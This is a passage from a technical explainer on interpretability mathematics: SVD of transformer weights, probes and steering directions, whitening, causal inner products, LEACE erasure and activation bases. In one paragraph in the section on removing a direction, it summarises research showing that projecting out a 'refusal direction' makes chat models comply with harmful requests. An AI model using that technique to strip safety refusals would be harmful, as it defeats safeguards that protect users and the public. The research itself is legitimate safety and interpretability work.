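If two singular values are equal, their singular vectors are not unique. One can rotate v₁ and v₂ within the plane they span, rotate u₁ and u₂ by the same angle, and get the same matrix. If the values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can have the same effect:

```
| 1.01  0    |        | 1     0.01 |
| 0     0.99 |        | 0.01  1    |
```

Both matrices have singular values 1.01 and 0.99, and their entries differ by at most 0.01. The singular vectors of the first lie along the axes, but those of the second lie along the diagonals, 45 degrees away. With singular values this close, only the plane the vectors span is well defined. Before interpreting a single direction, it is worth checking the gap to the neighbouring singular values, or adding a little noise to the weights to see whether the direction moves. Millidge judged that the singular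 values of the OV matrices he and Black had studied were far enough apart for this not to be a serious problem.

A more basic difficulty is that the SVD always returns perpendicular directions, whether or not the model's features are perpendicular. Suppose a head reads a cat feature along (1, 0) and writes (1, 0), and reads a dog feature along (0, 1) and writes (0.6, 0.8). The two write directions are 53 degrees apart, perhaps because cats and dogs have a lot in common. The head's matrix has columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and its SVD is

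| Singular value | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | cat + dog | (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two |
| 0.63 | cat − dog | (0.45, −0.89), the difference between the two |

Neither of the head's actual write directions appears among the singular vectors. The word lists could still look convincing, with pets in general at the top of the first list, and cat words and dog words at opposite ends of the second. The heads that Millidge and Black describe, with their broad topics and opposed pairs such as fire and ice, would look much the same if this was happening.

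The SVD matches the features more closely if one is much stronger than the other. If the head writes the cat feature ten times as strongly as the dog feature, the first write direction is within half a degree of the cat feature. But the second write direction must be perpendicular to the first, so it is still 37 degrees from the dog feature. A 64-dimensional head also has at most 64 write directions, so if it handles more than 64 features, some must share directions.

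Finally, a large singular value doesn't guarantee a large effect. The length of a term's output is σ|v · x|, and we can't tell from the weights alone how large v · x usually is. In the matrix M at the start of this section, the larger singular value belongs to the direction (1, 1), but the input (2, −2) is orthogonal to that direction, so the smaller term produces the whole output. On real text, the average squared length of a term's output is σ² times the average of (v · x)².

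Manvi and Tajreen measured outputs on 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text. For each write direction, they computed the share of the layer's squared output that lay along it, minus the share along a random direction. In layer 12, this difference averaged 0.015 for the leading directions of the whole W_out. They also split the matrix into blocks of columns and took the SVD of each block, and the difference averaged 0.122 for those directions. They concluded that a single SVD of the whole matrix summarises the layer's real output poorly.

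However, the two averages are not comparable. With the default block size of 512, the 9,216 columns form 18 blocks, and two directions from each make 36. The shares of 36 perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1, so their average can't exceed 0.028. The whole-matrix directions averaged 0.015, which means that together they captured more than half of the output, so the largest singular values did account for much of the matrix's output in this layer. The block directions can average 0.122 only because they overlap, so the same output is counted several times. The blocks also depend on the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary.

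### Learning which directions a task needs

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) asked how many singular directions GPT-2 Small needs for a given task. They took the SVD of every QK, OV, W_in and W_out matrix, with biases included, and gave each direction a mask, a number between 0 and 1. They froze the model's weights and trained the masks to keep its predictions close to the original ones, with a penalty on the sum of the masks to push as many as possible towards zero.

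In the OV and MLP matrices, a mask of 1 keeps the direction's reading from the original prompt, and a mask of 0 replaces it with the reading from an altered prompt that has a different answer. In the QK matrices, a mask of 0 removes the term.

They used three standard tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to complete sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary. In the greater-than task, it has to complete "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year. In the pronoun task, it has to continue "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he".

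| Task | Directions masked out | KL divergence from original | Accuracy (masked / original) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | – | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

KL divergence measures how far the masked model's predicted probabilities are from the original's, and zero means they are identical. The pronoun result is good, but IOI accuracy fell by nine percentage points, and only a third of the greater-than predictions matched exactly. Exact matching may understate performance on the greater-than task, since many different years are correct. Choosing the directions with the largest singular values, or random ones, gave much higher KL divergence than the learned masks.

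A direction in layer 11 shows why the singular value was a poor guide to the mask. Its singular value was 22.07, the largest of the pronoun-related directions that Ahmad and colleagues list, and its top tokens included "herself" and "her", but its mask was almost zero. Its average reading was 0.755 on prompts that called for "he" and 0.774 on prompts that called for "she", so it wrote nearly the same thing for both. A direction in layer 10 had a singular value of only 9.15, but its average readings on the two sets of prompts were −0.273 and 0.652, and its mask was 1.

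Deleting the layer 11 direction may still be unsafe. Masking it replaces one reading with another that is almost identical, but deleting it would remove a constant push of about 17 units towards feminine words. The masks for OV and MLP matrices identify directions that carry the difference between two prompts, so they can miss other directions that the model needs.

Ahmad and colleagues also examined one attention head, known from earlier work to copy names in the IOI task. They found separate roles for several directions in its QK matrix. The first direction gave a very high score to the first token of the text. The seventh separated names, which averaged 3.52, from actions such as "went" and "gave", which averaged −4.44. The 28th had the highest mask of the three, 0.97, and they interpreted it as detecting names. That label fits only loosely, because "Kevin" scored 5.22 at its first mention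 but 2.07 at its second, lower than "and", which scored between 2.92 and 3.85.

Replacing the pronoun directions' readings with their averages from prompts of the opposite gender tests whether the directions cause the model's choice. The replacement changed 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the strength of the change raised these figures to 100% and 67%, and at five times the strength both were 100%. The directions clearly affect the model's choice of pronoun, but changing them without this amplification doesn't fully control it.

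These experiments show that a small set of singular directions can account for much of a model's performance on a task, but not that singular directions are better for this than other directions in the same matrices. Testing that would require learning masks over a randomly rotated basis too and comparing the results.

### When attention heads align with features

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, made a comparison of this kind for QK matrices. In a QK matrix, both sets of singular vectors read: u reads the token that is attending, and v reads the token it may attend to. A pair of tokens with residual vectors x and y has the score

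σ₁(u₁ · x)(v₁ · y) + σ₂(u₂ · x)(v₂ · y) + …

They began with a toy model in which they could see the features. It stored 20 features in 10 dimensions and had one attention head, which had to attend whenever one particular feature was in the first token and another was in the second. After training, the head had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along the two features.

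They also proved that, in this case, if the head has to detect only the feature x₁, its singular vector u₁ points along C⁻¹x₁, where C is the sum of xxᵀ over all the features that can appear in the attending token. When the features are spread evenly in all directions, C is a multiple of the identity matrix, so u₁ lines up exactly with x₁.

Otherwise the direction for reading a feature differs from the direction for writing it. Suppose there are two features, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the head has to detect the first. The formula gives (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the second feature and 37 degrees from the first. This is the best direction for reading the first feature without picking up the second. An earlier layer would write (1, 0) to represent the first feature, so adding (0.8, −0.6) to the residual stream would not be the same as adding that feature.

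With several pairs of features, the toy model changed the directions of the features. In a version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond to 20 pairs with different strengths. All 20 pairs aligned with singular vectors, the strongest first, and the features in them became perpendicular to the others. In a real model, many heads and layers use the same features, so the model may not be able to rearrange them for one head.

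Franco and colleagues used the features of sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 to estimate how uneven real features are. They then gave the toy model similarly uneven features, held those fixed, and trained only the head. The average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, even when the features were close to the most uneven case in GPT-2. A cosine of 0.75 is an angle of about 41 degrees, so the features and singular vectors are clearly related but far from an exact match.

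Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so they tested a consequence of the idea. If a head attends because of a few features, and those features line up with singular vectors, then a few terms should dominate the sum above. Since attention depends on differences between scores, they compared the score of each attended token with the average score of the others. They studied the heads involved in IOI in Pythia-160M, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training. The sums became sparser during training, and by the end one to four terms were typically enough to reach the total. GPT-2 gave similar results on 128 prompts, though the number of terms varied from head to head.

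Rotating the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values the same made the sparsity disappear. This is good evidence that the directions matter and that the result isn't a side effect of a few large singular values. The terms that contributed most often had some of the smallest singular values.

The count of one to four terms is less convincing, because some terms are negative. If the terms are 5, 4, −3 and −4, the total is 2 and the first term alone exceeds it, but the other three are also large. The separate sparsity measure used for the rotation test doesn't have this problem.

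The sparsity is useful even without proof that each direction is a feature. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024), Franco and Crovella used it to trace which earlier heads influence the attention of later ones in GPT-2. Most of the connections they found also affected the model's performance on IOI. *From Weights to Concepts* applies SVD to OV matrices in CLIP. It uses the singular vectors to identify concepts within a head and edits the model by changing singular values.

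### Small singular values and random matrices

Many people discard the smallest singular values as noise. To check whether they are, one needs to know what the singular values of a random matrix look like. For a large m × n matrix of independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation s, where n is at least m, nearly all the singular values lie between

s(√n − √m) and s(√n + √m).

This range comes from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which also gives the distribution of the singular values within it. For a 768 × 3,072 matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.02, the range is about 0.55 to 1.66. A newly initialised matrix of that shape has no singular values near zero, so if a trained one has singular values much smaller than 0.55, training must have made it shrink certain directions.

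In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the weights of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1 8B with this baseline. Query, key and value matrices had many singular values above the random range, and several MLP matrices had singular values both above and below it. The singular values of attention output matrices were mostly within the range.

They then compared the read directions of each matrix with the principal axes of its input activations, taking each direction's highest cosine similarity with any axis. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, this was above 0.5 for directions at both ends of the singular value spectrum and much lower in between. In 768 dimensions, chance alone would give a highest similarity of roughly 0.12. So the matrix amplified some of the main directions in its input and shrank others.

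To test whether these directions mattered, they sorted each matrix's singular values by size, split them into ten equal groups, and set one group at a time to zero. Removing the largest tenth raised Pythia's perplexity most. In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle. A small singular value can have a large effect if the input is large along its read direction. For example, a singular value of 0.5 and an input component of 40 produce an output of size 20, compared with 5 for a singular value of 5 and an input component of 1.

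Fine-tuning made the small singular values more important. Staats and colleagues found that removing the smallest tenth from BERT hardly changed its accuracy on yes/no questions if they fine-tuned the model afterwards, but accuracy fell sharply if they fine-tuned it first. According to the version published at NeurIPS in 2025, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential tenth after fine-tuning.

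A singular value outside the random range shows that training changed the matrix, but not that the corresponding direction is interpretable. *S2D* attributes extreme singular values mostly to the optimizer. Singular values inside the random range don't rule out structure either. The singular values of W_O depend on the arbitrary basis of the head's values, so a W_O that looks random can still be part of an OV matrix with a lot of structure.

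### When singular directions are the model's own units

SVD is best suited to networks with no nonlinearities. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) cites earlier work showing that in deep linear networks, SVD nearly fully describes how the network learns a hierarchy of concepts. An attention head is fairly close to linear in this sense. Once the attention weights are fixed, the head's output is a sum over the SVD terms of its OV matrix, and neither the input nor the output space of that matrix has a privileged basis that would be a better choice than the singular vectors. The attention score is also a sum over the SVD terms of the QK matrix. Merullo and colleagues found singular directions useful for tracing communication between heads, and the rotation test of Franco and colleagues supports these directions for at least some QK matrices.

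The case for SVD is weaker for MLPs. In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) split MLP matrices into what they call detector-effector units. In each unit, one singular vector detects a pattern in the input and controls how strongly the other is written. They measured each unit's direct contribution to the predictions of GPT-2 models. Their method found the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a separate model, such as sparse autoencoders, and it stayed faithful to the original weights.

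Speed is an advantage of SVD, but its exact reconstruction of the weight matrix is no reason to prefer singular directions, because the terms from any other complete basis also add up to the original matrix exactly. In an MLP, the singular directions also aren't independent parts of the computation, even though they are perpendicular. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so if two read directions of W_in both excite the same neuron, GELU acts on their sum, and the effect of one depends on the other.

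MLP neurons may be a better basis than singular directions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders do, and used them to trace how models produce their outputs. Singular directions could still be useful, but they would have to improve on this basis, which the model already has.

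Another option is to split each matrix into rank-one terms but choose them differently from the SVD. Goodfire (2026) published a method that learns how to split a model's parameters into parts. According to *SVD and VPD*, by the blogger bigsnarfdude, it finds rank-one pieces of each matrix that can be removed when the model doesn't need them, in any combination, even one chosen to do the most damage. Unlike the SVD, this method tests what the pieces do, but it takes much more computation.

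SVD can also work well when we have reason to expect one dominant direction. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* subtracts a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and keeps only the first singular term of each difference to find out what the fine-tuning taught. The method succeeded 85–98% of the time on one set of test models, trained on synthetic documents, but only 18–38% of the time on models trained on conversation transcripts, which was close to the baseline.

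We can therefore reasonably treat singular directions as candidate units of the model and test them one at a time. A direction is a plausible unit if its singular value is well separated from its neighbours, real inputs vary along it, and changing an input's component along it within the normal range has the predicted effect. It should also explain the behaviour better than directions from a rotated basis with the same singular values. Some directions in attention heads meet several of these conditions, but listing a direction's top tokens does not test any of them.

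## Dot products, angles and projections of activations

Singular directions come from a model's weights. Researchers also find directions from its activations, for example by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They measure the angle between two such directions, use a direction to detect a concept, add it to activations to change the model's behaviour (steering), or remove it from activations. Most of these operations use dot products, which can change when the coordinates change.

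### Angles that depend on the coordinates

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Rotating both vectors keeps it the same, because a rotation preserves every dot product. Other changes of basis usually don't:

```
A = | 1  1 |        A⁻¹ = | 1  -1 |
    | 0  1 |              | 0   1 |
```

The matrix A leaves (1, 0) unchanged and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1), so the angle between the two vectors goes from 90 to 45 degrees and their cosine from 0 to 0.71. As with a rotation, the later weights can compensate. If the reading rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, −1) and (0, 1), they return the same values as before, and the model computes the same function.

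Inside an attention head, changes of basis other than rotations can preserve the function, so the cosine between two value vectors is arbitrary. In a residual stream with RMSNorm and folded gains, only rotations preserve the function, so cosines are well defined, but they can still mislead. Two unrelated activations with 1,280 coordinates of standard deviation one typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. If both also have an outlier coordinate of 20, the cosine rises to about 0.24, even if that coordinate is the same on every text. Subtracting the average activation before computing the cosine avoids this problem.

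Comparing a probe (a row of weights that detects a concept) with a steering vector needs extra care, because rows and columns transform differently. Under A, the column (1, 0) stays the same but the row (1, 0) becomes (1, −1), so their cosine falls from 1 to 0.71. Yao and colleagues note that researchers routinely make this comparison because both are stored as lists of the same length. The comparison is meaningful only if there is a reason to trust the angles in the chosen coordinates.

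### Covariance and whitening

Activations vary more in some directions than in others. If μ is the average activation, their covariance matrix is

Σ = the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ.

Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The variance of the readings wᵀx is wᵀΣw. For example, take two coordinates with variance 1 and covariance 0.8:

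```
Σ = | 1    0.8 |        Σ⁻¹ = (1 / 0.36) |  1    -0.8 |
    | 0.8  1   |                         | -0.8   1   |
```

The variance is 1.8 along the diagonal through (1, 1) and 0.2 along the diagonal through (1, −1). Whitening multiplies activations by Σ^(−1/2), which divides the component along each diagonal by its standard deviation. This shrinks the first component by a factor of 1.34 and stretches the second by 2.24, so the variance is 1 in every direction.

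After whitening, the dot product of two vectors u and v is uᵀΣ⁻¹v. This number does not change under any invertible change of basis A, because Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and the factors of A cancel. But it does depend on the texts used to estimate Σ. In the example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular before whitening and have a cosine of −0.8 afterwards.

### Detecting a concept and moving along it

Suppose that activations with and without some concept both have the covariance Σ above, and that their means differ by δ = (1, 0). The concept moves activations along the first coordinate only, but using both coordinates detects it better. The second coordinate has the same mean in both groups, so it is useless by itself, but it tends to be high when the first is high for unrelated reasons. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first therefore cancels much of this shared variation. With the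 row (1, −0.8), the means still differ by 1, but the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6.

If the activations are Gaussian, a random example with the concept scores higher than one without it 76% of the time using (1, 0), and 88% of the time using (1, −0.8). This probability is the AUROC, which is 0.5 at chance. In general, the row whose scores have the largest gap between means relative to their standard deviation is Σ⁻¹δ, the linear discriminant.

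The best probe direction, (1, −0.8), is less natural for steering than δ. Adding δ moves an activation from a typical place in one group to the matching place in the other. Adding the probe direction moves it just as far along the first coordinate but also lowers the second, although the two coordinates usually rise and fall together. After whitening, this step has length 2.85, compared with 1.67 for δ, so it produces a more unusual activation.

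Stefan Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction in 2014 for brain recordings. They called a decoder's weights a filter, and they called the direction along which a signal changes the recordings a pattern. A filter can put a large weight on a sensor just to cancel noise, so the weights alone don't show where the signal is. Multiplying a filter by the covariance of the recordings turns it into a pattern. In our example, Σ(1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0), which points along δ. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes* uses this method to find which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder's decisions.

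*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that the discriminant and the mean difference point the same way only if δ is an eigenvector of Σ, and that their cosine is at least the smallest eigenvalue of Σ divided by the largest. Here the bound is only 0.2/1.8 ≈ 0.11, while the true cosine is 0.78. When variances differ by a factor of thousands, the bound is close to zero.

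### Probes and mean differences in language models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the distinction matters in practice. A covariance matrix with thousands of dimensions has no inverse if one estimates it from fewer examples than dimensions, so they added a multiple of the identity matrix first:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ.

As λ grows, w moves from the discriminant towards the mean difference. In our example, λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4) and λ = 10 gives about (1, −0.07).

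They tried 13 values of λ and the mean difference itself for both truthfulness and positive sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Stronger steering changes behaviour more whatever the direction, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

Detection worked best when λ was one to three times the average variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference.

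| | Truthfulness | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Steering effect of the best probe, relative to the mean difference | 21–64% | 99–111% |
| Gain from the best direction over the mean difference | under 10% | 27–56% |

Truthfulness fits the filter and pattern account well. Sentiment does not seem to, because the best probe steered as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two did better than either. Sadeghi and Becker attribute most of this exception to using different kinds of text for probing and steering. With matching texts, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

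The mean difference and the probe direction differed less on a third concept, "unknown". They steered the models towards it to make them decline questions that they would otherwise answer wrongly and inconsistently. The mean difference raised the share of these questions that the models declined by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, and the probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18. A probe direction can therefore be a good steering vector, but we can't predict whether it will be from how accurately the probe detects the concept.

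### The causal inner product

An inner product is a generalised dot product uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) looks for an inner product that reflects meaning.

They start by showing that a model's predictions don't determine the inner product. Let h be the vector that enters the unembedding, and let u be a token's row of W_U, written as a column. The token's logit is u · h. For any invertible A, replacing every u with Au and every h with (A⁻¹)ᵀh leaves all logits the same. Adding one fixed vector to every u also leaves the probabilities the same, because it adds the same amount to every logit. For example, adding (10, 10) to the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) raises their cosine from 0 to 0.995. The method uses differences between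 rows because adding a fixed vector to every row doesn't change them.

Where only rotations preserve the model's function, the angles between differences are well defined, but they still need not reflect meaning.

For the concept male→female, let d be the row for "queen" minus the row for "king". The reading d · h is the log odds of "queen" against "king", so d measures the concept. A steering vector s should increase this reading without changing the reading for any concept that can vary independently of male→female. So we want s · d > 0, and s · d′ = 0 for the corresponding row difference d′ of each such concept. English→French is one, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Park, Choe and Veitch call these two concepts causally separable. English→French and English→Russian are not causally separable, because they can't vary independently.

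A causal inner product, with matrix M, makes the directions d and d′ of causally separable concepts perpendicular, so dᵀMd′ = 0. The steering vector s = Md therefore satisfies the requirement that s · d′ = 0.

Finding M directly would require identifying thousands of concepts. Instead, the method assumes that if we pick a random word from the vocabulary, its readings along the steering vectors of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Learning that a random word is French, for example, hardly helps us guess whether it refers to a woman. If C is the covariance of the unembedding rows, the assumption means that

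(Md)ᵀC(Md′) = dᵀMCMd′ = 0.

Choosing M = C⁻¹ makes MCM equal to M, so this condition becomes dᵀMd′ = 0. The causal inner product is then dᵀC⁻¹d′, which is the ordinary dot product after whitening the unembedding rows. This choice isn't unique, because one number per dimension remains free, and Park, Choe and Veitch say they have no principle for setting these numbers.

The experiments used Llama 2 7B and 27 concepts, each defined by 4 to 63 pairs of single-token words. For every concept except thing→part, the differences between paired words lined up with the concept's average direction much better than differences between random word pairs did. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, while related ones, such as different verb endings, were not. The ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, but not in Gemma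 2B, where the causal inner product still did.

In a steering test, the male→female vector C⁻¹d was added to h after the prompt "Long live the". "Queen" became the most likely next word, "king" dropped out of the top five, and the odds of "King" against "king" stayed about the same. This test mostly repeats the inner product measurements, because the change in log odds between two words is the dot product of the added vector and the difference between their rows of W_U, whatever the prompt. A separate test on real activations was more informative. The French→Spanish direction distinguished French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the male→female direction did not.

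### How much whitening explains

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe et al., 2025) extended the method to categories such as "mammal" within "animal", and again found perpendicular directions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq et al., 2025) showed that the same patterns appear where they shouldn't. After whitening, words for joy were spread around zero on the sadness direction, although one would expect them to be negative. Perpendicular directions also appeared for made-up categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and with an untrained, random unembedding matrix.

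Whitening largely explains this. If there were no more tokens than dimensions, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, so any invented categories would fit the theory. Real vocabularies are larger, but random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. A small causal inner product between two concepts is therefore weak evidence that the model treats them as independent. This affects later work such as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which takes near-zero values as a sign that concepts are approximately separable. Such values should be compared with those for random categories after the same whitening. The critique applies less to the alignment between word pairs, because random pairs didn't show it.

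Whitening can be useful without being causal. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on unembedding vectors learned meaningful features only when the vectors were whitened. Whitening evens out the variances along particular directions. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) separated the effect of evening out the variances from the effect of the directions by whitening with fake covariance matrices that had the real eigenvalues but random eigenvectors.

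In tests on 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening beat a plain rotation at carrying concept directions from one language to another in 50.3% of cases. Fake whitening did so in 51.0%, so neither helped.

Another of their results fits the causal inner product better. In 13 of the 17 models, concept directions taken from activations lay more in the low-variance directions of the unembedding than random directions did. In the four models they checked, differences between the unembedding rows of paired words leaned towards high-variance directions. Multiplying these differences by C⁻¹ would turn them into something like the concept directions from activations, because C⁻¹ amplifies low-variance directions most. This supports the general form of the relationship between measuring and steering directions but doesn't show that C⁻¹ is exactly the right matrix.

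### Removing a direction

The simplest way to remove a direction v of length one from an activation x is orthogonal projection, which replaces x with x − (v · x)v. For example, removing (1, 0) from (3, 1) gives (0, 1). The new activation has a dot product of zero with any weight matrix row parallel to v, and no smaller change to x would achieve this.

Arditi and colleagues (2024) took the difference between chat models' average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding this vector to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, and projecting it out made them comply with harmful ones. They concluded that a single direction mediates refusal. Yao and colleagues note that the two interventions test different things, because the effect of adding the vector depends on its length, while the effect of projecting it out depends only on the line it lies along.

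Other probes may still detect a concept after we project out one direction. In our example, removing the best probe direction, (1, −0.8), leaves a component along (0.8, 1), where the group means still differ and a new probe can reach an AUROC of 0.63. Removing the mean difference direction, (1, 0), works better because it gives both groups the same mean.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor of group membership can beat the best constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all groups have the same mean activation. They call this failure of linear prediction linear guardedness. Equal means are enough because a linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's mean. Under a convex loss, replacing the outputs within a group by their average never increases the average loss. If all groups share a mean,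 that average is the same constant for every group, so guessing the constant does at least as well as the predictor.

Projecting out the mean difference guarantees this, but it changes activations more than necessary. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) whitens the activations, projects out the direction that correlates with the concept, and reverses the whitening. For two groups, this simplifies to

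x − (p · (x − μ))δ,

where p is the discriminant Σ⁻¹δ, rescaled so that p · δ = 1. LEACE therefore measures the concept with the best probe and subtracts along the mean difference.

In our example, p = (1, −0.8). If the overall mean is zero, the dot product of p with (3, 1) is 2.2, and LEACE changes the activation to (0.8, 1). Orthogonal projection sets the first coordinate to 0, while LEACE keeps the part of it that the second coordinate predicts. With two groups of equal size, the average squared change is 0.61 for LEACE and 1.25 for orthogonal projection. LEACE is called an oblique projection because it moves points along δ onto a line that isn't perpendicular to δ. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear map with a constant shift achieves guardedness with a smaller average squared change, whichever inner product measures the change.

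### What linear erasure leaves behind

Linear guardedness does not prevent nonlinear predictors from recovering a concept. Suppose that one group's activations are all 0, and half of the other group's are −1 and half are 1. The means are equal, but squaring the activation separates the groups perfectly, and a later MLP could do something similar. The rest of the network may also recompute the concept from other tokens. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing, to measure how much a language model relies on parts of speech.

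The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) points out that a linear probe trained to its optimum on that data has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so this result is not evidence that the erasure works on new data.

Their main concern is erasing one label while keeping another that correlates with it. A hospital might share the activations of an image model so that others can diagnose pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) from chest X-rays, but want to hide which patients had a chest tube. Suppose that 80% of patients with a tube have the diagnosis, compared with 20% of those without. Let m₁ and m₀ be the mean activations with and without the diagnosis, and suppose that tube status makes no difference to either. The means for patients with and without a tube are then

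0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀ and 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀.

These are equal only if m₁ = m₀, in which case no linear probe can detect the diagnosis. So an eraser that hides tube status from linear probes both overall and within each diagnosis also removes any linear signal for the diagnosis.

LEACE guarantees only overall guardedness. He and colleagues applied it to four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. In every model, the erased attribute remained detectable among images with the same task label. A related method, SPLINCE, preserves both overall guardedness and the covariance between the activations and the task label, so by the same argument it must leave the attribute linearly detectable within at least one task group.

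Their own variant equalises the means within each task group instead. On the chest X-rays, it recovered most of the linear diagnostic accuracy that LEACE had lost. Within each diagnosis, tube status was not much easier to detect than after LEACE. The variant gives up the overall guarantee, which makes sense if the recipient is supposed to learn the diagnosis and can already guess tube status from it.

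## Finding a basis from activations, and when there are too many features for one

A probe or a mean difference finds the direction of one concept a researcher has already chosen. To describe everything in a layer's activations, we need a full set of directions, preferably found without choosing the concepts in advance.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual starting point. We run the model on many texts, collect the activations at one layer, subtract their average, and compute the covariance matrix Σ. The eigenvectors of Σ are the principal components. They are perpendicular, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along it, so we can order them from largest variance to smallest. They are also the write directions in the SVD of the matrix whose columns are the centred activations.

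Projecting the centred activations onto the first k components gives a smaller average squared reconstruction error than projecting them onto any other k directions. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, point out that asking for more components doesn't change the ones already found. Non-negative matrix factorisation, a related method that allows no negative entries in the directions or the coefficients, lacks this property. The method suits ReLU neurons, whose activations are never negative, and researchers used it to split the 256-dimensional activations of the game-playing program AlphaZero into 36 directions.

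Activations can vary a lot along a direction that doesn't matter to the rest of the network. In the earlier probing example, the activations have variance 1.8 along (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1), so the first principal component accounts for 90% of the variance. If the next layer multiplies these activations only by the row (1, −1), keeping just the first component would delete everything the layer uses, because the row's dot product with any multiple of (1, 1) is zero.

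PCA also shares a weakness with the SVD of weights: it always returns perpendicular directions, even when the features aren't perpendicular.

### Using gradients to choose the basis

One way to improve on PCA is to measure how much later computation depends on each direction. Hänni and colleagues describe a method for this that Graziani and colleagues tried on an image model. It multiplies each singular value by the average rate at which the output changes along the corresponding direction. This reranks the directions without changing them.

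Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, use gradients to choose the directions too. Their method, LIB, relies on the Jacobian, a matrix whose entries give the rate at which each feature in the next layer changes as we move the activation along each direction in the current one. For a linear layer, the Jacobian is just the weight matrix. For a nonlinear layer, it varies from one input to another. The method has three steps:

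1. Subtract the mean activation, rotate to the principal components, drop those with almost no variance, and whiten the rest.
2. Compute the Jacobian to the next layer for many inputs, and stack these matrices on top of each other.
3. Take the SVD of the stack. Rotate the activations to its read directions, drop those with singular values near zero, and scale each of the others by its singular value.

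LIB starts at the last layer and works backwards, because each Jacobian depends on the features chosen for the layer after it.

In the example above, the next layer's reading after whitening is 0.63 times the coordinate along (1, −1) and doesn't depend on the coordinate along (1, 1). The Jacobian is therefore (0, 0.63) for every input, so LIB drops (1, 1), which PCA ranked first, and keeps (1, −1), which PCA ranked last.

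Bushnaq and colleagues first tested LIB on five small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. These models compute the answer with waves of a few frequencies. In the middle layer, about 14 principal components across the five models seemed irrelevant to later computation, compared with 3 LIB directions. But only one of the five models had LIB directions that were clearly more likely than principal components to track a single frequency.

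LIB did better on small image classifiers with two hidden layers. One direction in each layer carried almost all the information about whether an image showed an animal or a vehicle, while PCA spread this information over several directions. The direction in the final layer separated the two categories with an AUROC of 0.932, close to the whole model's 0.946. Setting the activation along this direction to its average for the correct category raised the model's accuracy on all ten classes from 47.6% to 54.6%. This gives the network part of the answer, so some improvement is unsurprising, but the result shows that the network uses the direction in the expected way.

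The method didn't help with language models. In GPT-2 Small, the first four LIB directions tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others had no clear meaning. One direction responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this didn't explain the texts that activated it moderately. The principal components looked much the same. In either basis, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80–95% of the connections between features in neighbouring layers without raising the loss by more than 0.1, with at most a slight advantage for LIB.

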